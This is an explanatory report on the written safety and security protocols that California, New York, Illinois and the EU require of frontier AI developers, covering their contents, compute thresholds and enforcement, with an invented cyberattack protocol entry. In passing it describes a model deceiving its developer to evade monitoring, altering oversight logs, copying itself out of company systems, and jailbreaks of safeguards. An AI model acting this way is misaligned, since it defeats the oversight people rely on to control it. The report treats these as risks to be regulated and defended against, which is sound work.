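# Written safety and security protocols as a legal requirement for frontier AI developers: what they must contain and how regulators can check compliance

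## What is a safety and security protocol, and how did it become a legal duty?

A safety and security protocol is a document in which a company that develops advanced AI models sets out how it will keep those models from causing severe harm. A few companies began writing such documents voluntarily in 2023. California has required the largest developers to write, publish and follow one since 1 January 2026. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2028, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar effect. The official names vary ("frontier AI framework" in the three states, "Safety and Security Framework" in Europe), but the documents are of the same kind, so this report calls them all "protocols".

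Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help a person with ordinary training in biology make a dangerous virus. Its protocol defines that level of help as unacceptable without extra protection. The protocol also describes a test to run before release. Volunteers plan parts of the work on paper, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and specialists score the plans to measure how much the model helped. Finally, the protocol lists what the company will do if the model helps a lot, such as adding filters that block such questions, tightening security around the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could run without any filters), and delaying release until a named executive confirms that both measures work. A developer can start by copying METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template that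 this nonprofit evaluator of AI models wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary company.

The level of help in the virus example is a capability threshold, a stated degree of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards. Fixing it in advance matters because a company that has just spent heavily on training has a strong commercial incentive to find the test results acceptable. None of the US state laws sets the threshold, so each developer chooses its own.

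The laws do specify which harms the protocol must address. SB 53, the California statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, lists the ways the harm must come about: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or commits an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, as well as any fall in a company's share price.

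This definition is narrower than it first appears. A billion-dollar cyberattack that a human criminal directs step by step with a model's help seems to fall outside it, because the human is supervising. So does harm that builds up over many small incidents. New York and Illinois use the same wording. The EU's counterpart, systemic risk, is broader. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

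### From company policies to statute

Anthropic published the first well-known protocol, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish a protocol before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text contained most of what later statutes would require, but it had no enforcement mechanism,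 so a company that missed the deadline or published an empty protocol faced only criticism.

California was already trying to turn the practice into law through Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill brought the phrase "safety and security protocol" into the legislative debate. Under the late version in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a large model, a developer had to have a written protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The bill also provided for annual outside audits and barred the release of models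 that posed an unreasonable risk.

Lawmakers passed the bill on 29 August 2024, after what Inside Global Tech called months of high-profile debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected chiefly to its coverage. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to protocols themselves, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

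Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection back up those disclosures. It favored setting the scope of regulation by combining training compute with other measures rather than relying on compute alone.

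Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, took up much of this advice. Its sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and amendments of 5 September 2025 gave the bill its final form as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. That is fair, because SB 53 dropped the shutdown capability, the mandatory audits and the limit on releases. It kept the duty to have a protocol. It also kept the compute threshold at the same number, which fits awkwardly with the reasoning of the veto.

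According to AGORA's copy of the legislature's findings, the major developers had already made protocols an industry best practice, but not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. SB 53 made this existing practice compulsory for a defined group of companies. That origin helps explain why the law lets each company decide what its protocol promises. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and reports that Newsom offered it to other states as a blueprint.

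New York also adopted a law modeled on SB 53, but only after enacting a different one. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. The signed text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) was closer to SB 1047. It kept the term "safety and security protocol", prohibited the deployment of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul had agreed to sign on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amending act (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with a text that follows SB 53 almost line by line, including the legislative findings. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act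 for Frontier AI Models*.

The rewritten law kept some of New York's own ideas, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can make rules under it. New York also requires a protocol that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires one that "describes" the developer's approach.

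Illinois was the third state to act. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reported that he told reporters Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. The act again uses California's definitions, and its main addition is a compulsory yearly audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 but postpones the protocol and the audit by a year, without postponing the transparency report that a developer publishes with each new model. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require the largest developers to summarise risk assessments made under a protocol it does not yet require. This probably matters little, since the same companies will be writing one for California anyway. Davis Wright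 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because no developer of such models is likely to stay out of all three states.

The European route is less direct. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but the protocol comes from the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the first commitment in the Code's Safety and Security chapter is to create, implement and update a Safety and Security Framework and to notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and providers that decline to sign it are still bound by the Act. Tech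 Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The Code also grew out of existing company practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) lists, for each measure in the Code's third draft, the matching passages from companies' public documents.

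| Law | In force | Legal name of the protocol | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier AI framework | Attorney General brings cases; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | Frontier AI framework | Attorney General brings cases; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law |
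| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; protocol and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Frontier AI framework | Attorney General brings cases; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Safety and Security Framework (in the Code of Practice) | European Commission, through its AI Office |

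In the EU, the duties applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring them. During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it still uses these talks first. Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

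South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government. It does not require them to publish a protocol. China requires security assessments and registration before a generative AI service opens to the public, but its guidance on catastrophic risks from frontier models remains voluntary.

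### Which developers the laws cover

In the US states everything starts from the amount of computation that went into training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. A standard rule of thumb gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter for the model to make its prediction, and about four more for the training software to work out how to correct the model. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the 10^26 threshold.

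The calculation counts only active parameters, the ones used to process each token, and in many large models these are a small part of the network. A model advertised as having a trillion parameters, but using only 50 billion per token, needs only about 5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 17 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the threshold.

The state laws also combine the computation used across the stages of training. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, has a frontier model, although neither stage alone would be enough. The statutes do not settle whether computation used to generate artificial training data also counts. In California and New York, the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, that much computation.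 A firm therefore does not become a frontier developer by lightly adapting another firm's giant model, but it does become one as soon as it begins a large enough training run of its own.

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about that many. The American figure is part of the legal definition, so a model that needed 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the statutes however dangerous it may be. The European figure creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

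Compute is at best a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. The American threshold of 10^26 may instead miss models that matter, as developers learn to get more ability out of less computation. New York's original act partly addressed this by covering any model that a developer had trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act dropped that clause. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. According to the law's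 findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

In the three states, a developer that passes the compute threshold must have a protocol only if it is a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory inside a large technology group qualifies on the group's revenue. A heavily funded start-up with no product to sell does not qualify, even if its model is as capable as any on the market. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have covered such a start-up, because they used a threshold of $100 million spent on computing instead of revenue. Revenue is easier for an outsider to check, and using it spares young firms the paperwork, but it measures a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance rather than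 the hazard of its model.

Frontier developers below the revenue line still have some duties. They must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, they may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about such risk. The civil penalty clauses in both California and New York name only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored its reporting duties.

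The EU has no revenue test of this kind. A provider of any size whose model carries systemic risk must manage that risk, though the Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports on individual models.

### Writing, publishing and following

SB 53's main requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its protocol. New York and Illinois use the same verbs. Each verb creates a separate duty, so a company can break any one of them while meeting the rest.

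The duty to write requires a developer to have a document that covers the topics listed in the statute. A developer whose safety practices are excellent but unwritten is in breach. The duty to publish concerns who can read the document. Anyone can check that a protocol is on the company's website, but not what the company has redacted.

The main change is the duty to follow the protocol. A company that ignored its own published threshold broke only a promise under the Seoul commitments, but in California it now breaks the law, because the penalty clause applies to any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Evidence of a breach, however, is in internal test records, security logs and minutes of release decisions, which outsiders can't see on the company's website. This duty is also in tension with the other two. The Attorney General could later try to prove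 that the company broke any precise promise in its published protocol, so a cautious lawyer will want fewer such promises.

In Europe, signatories of the Code must write a protocol, implement it and notify the AI Office of it, but the public may get only a summary, and only "as necessary". The regulator can therefore know much more about a developer's promises than the public can. In California, the document on the company's website is the same one that binds the company, apart from any redactions, and the state has no separate right under SB 53 to a fuller version.

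## What must the protocol contain?

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, requires a protocol to cover ten topics but lets the developer decide most of what to write about each. The Act requires a protocol that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" every topic. Illinois copied this wording, and New York changed it slightly. The EU's Code of Practice covers many of the same topics in about forty pages and sets conditions that many of the answers must meet. Most importantly, a company that signs the Code may not go ahead with a model whose risks fail the company's own test of acceptability.

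### California's ten topics

The first item on the list requires a developer to describe how its protocol incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not name any standards or define consensus, so the developer chooses what to follow and how closely. It might adopt a published information-security standard in full but devise its own methods for testing models, where there is less agreement.

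The developer must describe how it defines and assesses the capability thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Much of the rest of the protocol depends on these thresholds, which the developer may arrange in tiers. The developer chooses the abilities, the level, the tests and the pass mark, so a company that set its threshold absurdly high would appear to meet the requirement. The wording implies that a developer has thresholds, so a company that wrote only that its experts consider each model case by case would be taking a legal risk.

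The developer must then describe how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, so a general list of safety features would not be enough. But SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard or set a level to which the risk must be reduced.

The protocol must describe how the developer will review its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count. The statute does not define "extensively". If all of a company's engineers write code with an unreleased model, that presumably qualifies, while testing by a dozen researchers probably does not. The developer must decide where the threshold lies between these cases. The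 protocol need not identify the person who makes the decision, or commit the developer to holding a model back if the review goes badly.

The developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its mitigations. This probably does not require a developer to use any. A policy of using them only when the company's own staff lack the expertise is an approach, and arguably so is a policy of never using them. The latter would be embarrassing, however, because a large developer must disclose in each transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved.

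The protocol must also explain how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update, and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This leaves significant power with the company, because developers often adjust released models and each company's own rule will determine which adjustments the public hears about.

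SB 53 requires the protocol to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which covers the developer's own employees as well as outside hackers. On the natural reading, weights are still unreleased if customers can use the model only over the internet. The requirement no longer applies to weights that a company has posted for anyone to download. SB 53 does not specify how capable an attacker the defences must withstand, so a protocol can address this topic with defences that would stop only an amateur hacker or with ones that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

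The incident response section of the protocol must describe how the developer would detect and respond to critical safety incidents, but it need not cover other incidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from their alteration or theft. A theft of weights that has not injured anyone is therefore not a critical safety incident, and this part of the statute does not require a plan for it, though a sensible developer will have one. The fourth kind does not require harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

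A single line covers internal governance, requiring the developer to describe its practices for ensuring that it carries out everything above. A board committee, a safety officer, an internal audit team or a combination of these would satisfy the requirement.

Finally, the developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight mechanisms. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it to customers, with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's own code and computers. The model might, for example, alter the logs that staff use to check its work. SB 53 also requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule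 that the developer sets.

None of the ten topics requires a developer to state how much risk it is willing to accept. A protocol can describe thresholds, tests, safeguards and a review meeting without making clear what result would stop a release.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a protocol that describes, at a high level, the process a signatory must carry out for each model. The signatory identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the whole process at least once before it places a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it must define and justify in the protocol. A trigger point might be a certain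 amount of training compute, or the moment when a model first gets access to new tools.

The signatory must also approve its protocol internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

#### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. The signatory decides which of these additional risks are systemic, but it cannot skip any of the first four.

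For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. The Code specifies only an "appropriate" number and level of detail, but the scenarios determine how the model must be tested. If a scenario involves a skilled criminal group, the testers must get at least as much out of the model as that group could, for example by giving the model extra tools and computing time or by training it further.

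The tests must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed exercises. The signatory uses the results and other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than one whose safety the signatory has already established. The second is for a signatory that searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. That signatory must treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. California's statute only requires a company to describe its approach to using external evaluators.

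#### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

A systemic risk tier is a level of risk that the signatory defines in terms of what a model can do. The signatory may add other measures, such as how inclined the model is to misbehave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Without a higher tier, a company could have a model past the top of its scale and no agreed response to the next model. Tiers are required for the four risks on the Code's list. For any other risk, the signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

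In addition to tiers, the signatory needs acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding from a test result whether a risk is acceptable. Under a simple rule, a tier 2 model would be acceptable with certain safeguards and a tier 3 model would not be acceptable at all. The signatory must explain in the protocol why a model that passes the rule poses an acceptable risk, both for each risk separately and overall.

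The signatory must apply the rule with a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities, the model becomes more capable after the assessment, or attackers get past the safeguards.

Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code thus requires a result, acceptable risk, and California has no equivalent. The requirement is weakened because the company that wants to release the model also writes and applies the acceptance criteria. The company must justify those criteria to the AI Office, which sees the full protocol, but how much this duty restrains it will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a justification.

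#### Safeguards, forecasts and responsibilities

The protocol must describe, at a high level, the safeguards that each tier will require. The Code's examples, none of them mandatory, include filtering dangerous material out of training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and giving early access only to vetted users. The safeguards a signatory chooses must withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

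The chapter is most prescriptive about security. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, these must include insiders, a term that covers AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company's systems, and outside groups with no state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The signatory must add any other attackers it expects, such as a foreign intelligence service.

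An appendix then lists measures: a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, a review at least every six months of who has access, background checks on staff, and several dozen more. A company may substitute a different measure if it achieves the same objective. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt from all of these requirements, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

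The Code also requires a forecast, which no US state law does. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast helps the company plan. For example, if it expects to reach a tier in nine months but needs a year to build the safeguards for that tier, it learns this early enough to act. An honest forecast that turns out wrong does not appear to breach the Code, which requires only what the company can reasonably foresee.

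The protocol must also assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and assuring the board that the system works. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products own the risks they create. An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and an internal audit function reports to the board. Other structures are allowed, but under any structure the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work.

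Lastly, the signatory must state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed with a model, and if so, through what process. It is apparently allowed to answer that they have none.

### The EU's separate report on each model

A protocol covers all of a company's models. The AI Office relies on a second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, to find out what happened with a particular model. The signatory must provide this report by the time the model goes on the market. The full report may come up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version, with its reasons for proceeding, without delay.

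The core of the report is the signatory's justification, which must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and include the safety margin used. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. The report must also describe how the signatory made its decision and what part external evaluators played. The regulator can later hold the signatory to what it wrote.

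Much of the rest is evidence. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies the results, the method, the scoring and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. The samples matter because a summary score may not show that a model failed a test because the software crashed or the model refused to try, and someone who reads a few transcripts can often spot this.

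The report also describes the model and how the signatory intends it to behave, the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and any available reports by outside evaluators. It outlines the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The signatory must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is no riskier than a model the signatory has already established to be safe.

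### Where a law requires a description and where it requires a result

The two abandoned American texts were closer to the Code than the laws now in place. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final version of SB 1047, required a protocol to specify protections that, if successfully implemented, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risk. The original RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, also required protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". Under either text, the state could have argued that the protocol was inadequate even if the company followed it exactly. That argument is much harder to make under SB 53, because the law requires developers to describe their approach, and they can fully describe a weak one.

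Both texts also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the protocol allowed it.

| | SB 53, Illinois Act, amended RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first signed (replaced) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic form | Describe the approach to ten topics; in New York, describe in detail how the developer handles them | Specify protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Describe a process and carry it out |
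| Standards and best practices | Describe how the protocol incorporates them | Consider best practices in a yearly review | Consider best practices in a yearly review | Protocol and testing at least state of the art |
| Capability thresholds | Describe; the developer sets them | None; test for unreasonable risk | None; test for unreasonable risk | Measurable tiers for four named risks, at least one not yet reached |
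| Tests of modified models | Not listed | Describe in detail | Describe in detail | Test with the means that attackers would have |
| Safeguards | Describe, based on test results | **Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risk** | **Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk** | **Appropriate and robust under attack** |
| Decision to release | Describe the review | **No release if the risk is unreasonable** | **No release if the risk is unreasonable** | **No release unless the risk meets the developer's acceptance criteria** |
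| Outside assessment | Describe; Illinois adds a yearly audit | Yearly audit | None | External evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Security | Describe practices for unreleased weights | **Reasonable protections, including against sophisticated attackers** | Describe reasonable protections, including against sophisticated attackers | **Meet a goal that names the attackers; listed measures or equivalents** |
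| Incidents | Describe how the developer identifies and responds to them | Report to the Attorney General | Report to the state | Track, investigate and report to the AI Office |
| Internal governance | Describe practices | Designate responsible senior staff | Designate responsible senior staff in the protocol | Allocate four responsibilities |
| Internal use | Describe, including evasion of oversight | **No use, beyond training and evaluation, if the risk is unreasonable** | **Same ban as for release, except for development and evaluation** | **Same acceptance test as for release** |
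| Shutdown or withdrawal | Not listed | **Be able to shut down fully**; describe when | Not listed | **Withdraw or recall if necessary** |
| Updating | Describe, with any triggers | Describe the procedure in detail | Review yearly | Describe the process |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

Bold marks a requirement to achieve a result. The column for the three current state laws has none, but those laws require a developer to comply with its own protocol, so a result becomes binding once the developer promises it in that protocol.

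Both American bills also went further than the current laws by requiring a developer to test what others might do to a model after release. SB 1047's definition of such changes included further training, connecting the model to tools and removing its safeguards. The original RAISE Act also mentioned running the model with more computing power. The ten topics in the current laws don't explicitly include such changes, though a careful developer could cover them under the topic of thresholds. They matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

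In her signing memorandum, Governor Hochul objected that New York's first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is indeed a vague standard for a business to plan around. The amendment responded by removing the standard, but the ten topics that replaced it are no more specific about what counts as safe.

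New York's wording is a little stronger than California's, both because it requires detail and because the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to how the developer "handles" each topic. Handling a topic means doing something about it, so a New York developer would find it harder than a Californian one to defend a policy of never using third parties. The state's new AI office could probably use its rulemaking power to set how much detail a protocol needs. A rule that set one capability threshold for every developer would be harder to defend, because the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

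The Illinois Act keeps California's wording but also addresses governance through a yearly audit. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and will therefore report if the company has put nobody in charge.

### A worked entry on cyberattacks

Suppose a developer with customers in California and Europe is writing the cyberattack section of its protocol. The company and the figures below are invented.

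The developer first has to decide what the entry covers. For California, it could cover only unsupervised attacks by a model that are large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. The Code's definition of cyber offence is wider and includes making sophisticated attacks significantly easier for people to carry out, for example by automatically finding flaws in software or writing the code that exploits them. An entry that meets the wider definition will satisfy both, so the developer writes one entry with three scenarios. In the first, a criminal of modest skill uses the model to break into a hospital chain's systems. In the second, a model working unsupervised attacks a payment network. In the third, a model used by the company's own engineers breaks into the system that monitors it.

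The protocol then defines the tiers. In tier 1, the model speeds up a security professional's work but cannot complete an attack. In tier 2, the model, working alone, takes control of a simulated company network with no active defenders in at least one in ten attempts. In tier 3, it does the same, at the same minimum rate, against a well-maintained network whose defenders are trying to stop it. The company's current model is in tier 2, so the tiers satisfy the Code's condition that the model must not have reached all of them.

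The entry also has to specify how many attempts the testers will make, because a short test can easily miss a real ability. If a model's true success rate is one in ten, the chance that it fails every time in n independent attempts is:

0.9ⁿ

A model exactly at the threshold has about a 35% chance of failing all 10 attempts in a test and so appearing harmless. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4%. The developer commits to 30 attempts and treats a single success as reaching the tier, which provides at least part of its safety margin. It also promises to give the model the tools and computing budget of a well-funded criminal group, and to use a version of the model that does not refuse.

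For a model in tier 2, the listed safeguards are a filter that blocks requests for working attack code, identity checks for security professionals who need fuller access, and monitoring for accounts that appear to be attacking real networks. The acceptance criterion is that outside specialists have found no reliable way past the filter after 200 hours of trying. For tier 3, the developer writes that it will give access only to vetted organisations that defend important systems. The Code would require an acceptance criterion of this kind, while California would accept a description of the safeguards without one.

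The filter offers no protection if the weights are stolen, so the entry's security section commits the company to withstanding attacks by insiders and by the ten-person team in the Code's definition before any model reaches tier 2. The company cites RAND's guidance on securing model weights, which the Code mentions as relevant, for its standards and best practices, and notes which measures it has not adopted.

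The developer then writes down who does what. The head of research is responsible for the risk. The chief risk officer, who has no part in research or product work, prepares the assessment before each release and before extensive internal use of a new model, which this company defines as use by any team of more than 50 employees. An outside security firm repeats the tier tests and tries to break the safeguards. The chief executive decides whether to proceed, but cannot release a model that fails the acceptance criterion. A board committee receives the file.

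For internal use, the company runs the model's code in isolated environments, keeps its activity logs on a system that the model cannot reach, and requires a second employee to approve any action on the live network. Twice a year, staff give the model tasks that it could finish faster by evading the monitoring, and check whether it does. The company includes the findings in its summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

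If the monitoring catches a customer using the model in an attack, the company will suspend the account, preserve the records, warn the target and look for the same pattern elsewhere. The protocol needs separate reporting instructions for each regulator. Under the Code, an initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for other serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 15 days, but only if the attack meets its definition of a critical safety incident. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers for a week would be reportable in Europe, but might not be in California if nobody was hurt and a human had directed it.

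The forecast gives a 50% chance that one of the company's models will reach tier 3 within six months and an 80% chance within a year, assuming success rates on the tests keep rising as they have over the past two model generations. The company will revise the entry if a model reaches tier 3, if outsiders defeat the filter, or if a serious incident reveals a missed scenario. If an update raises a released model's success rate on the tier tests by more than five percentage points, the company will treat the model as substantially modified and publish a new transparency report.

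When the model is ready, the cyber part of the Model Report applies all this to the test results. It might record 11 successes in 30 attempts on the tier 2 network and none in 30 on the tier 3 network, attach five randomly chosen transcripts from each test, and include the security firm's own report. It would explain why the company considers a tier 2 model acceptable with its filter in place, and list events that would invalidate that reasoning, such as the publication of a reliable jailbreak or a new tool that lets the model run for days instead of hours.

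## How specific must a promise be before it can be enforced?

The hypothetical developer in the cyberattack example promised to run 30 test attempts, to have outsiders attack its filter for 200 hours, and to bar its chief executive from releasing a model that failed. SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises in their protocols, but it does not require promises that precise. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" is also binding in theory, but to enforce it the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the company would bring experts to testify that they were appropriate.

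### What counts as a violation

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own protocol.

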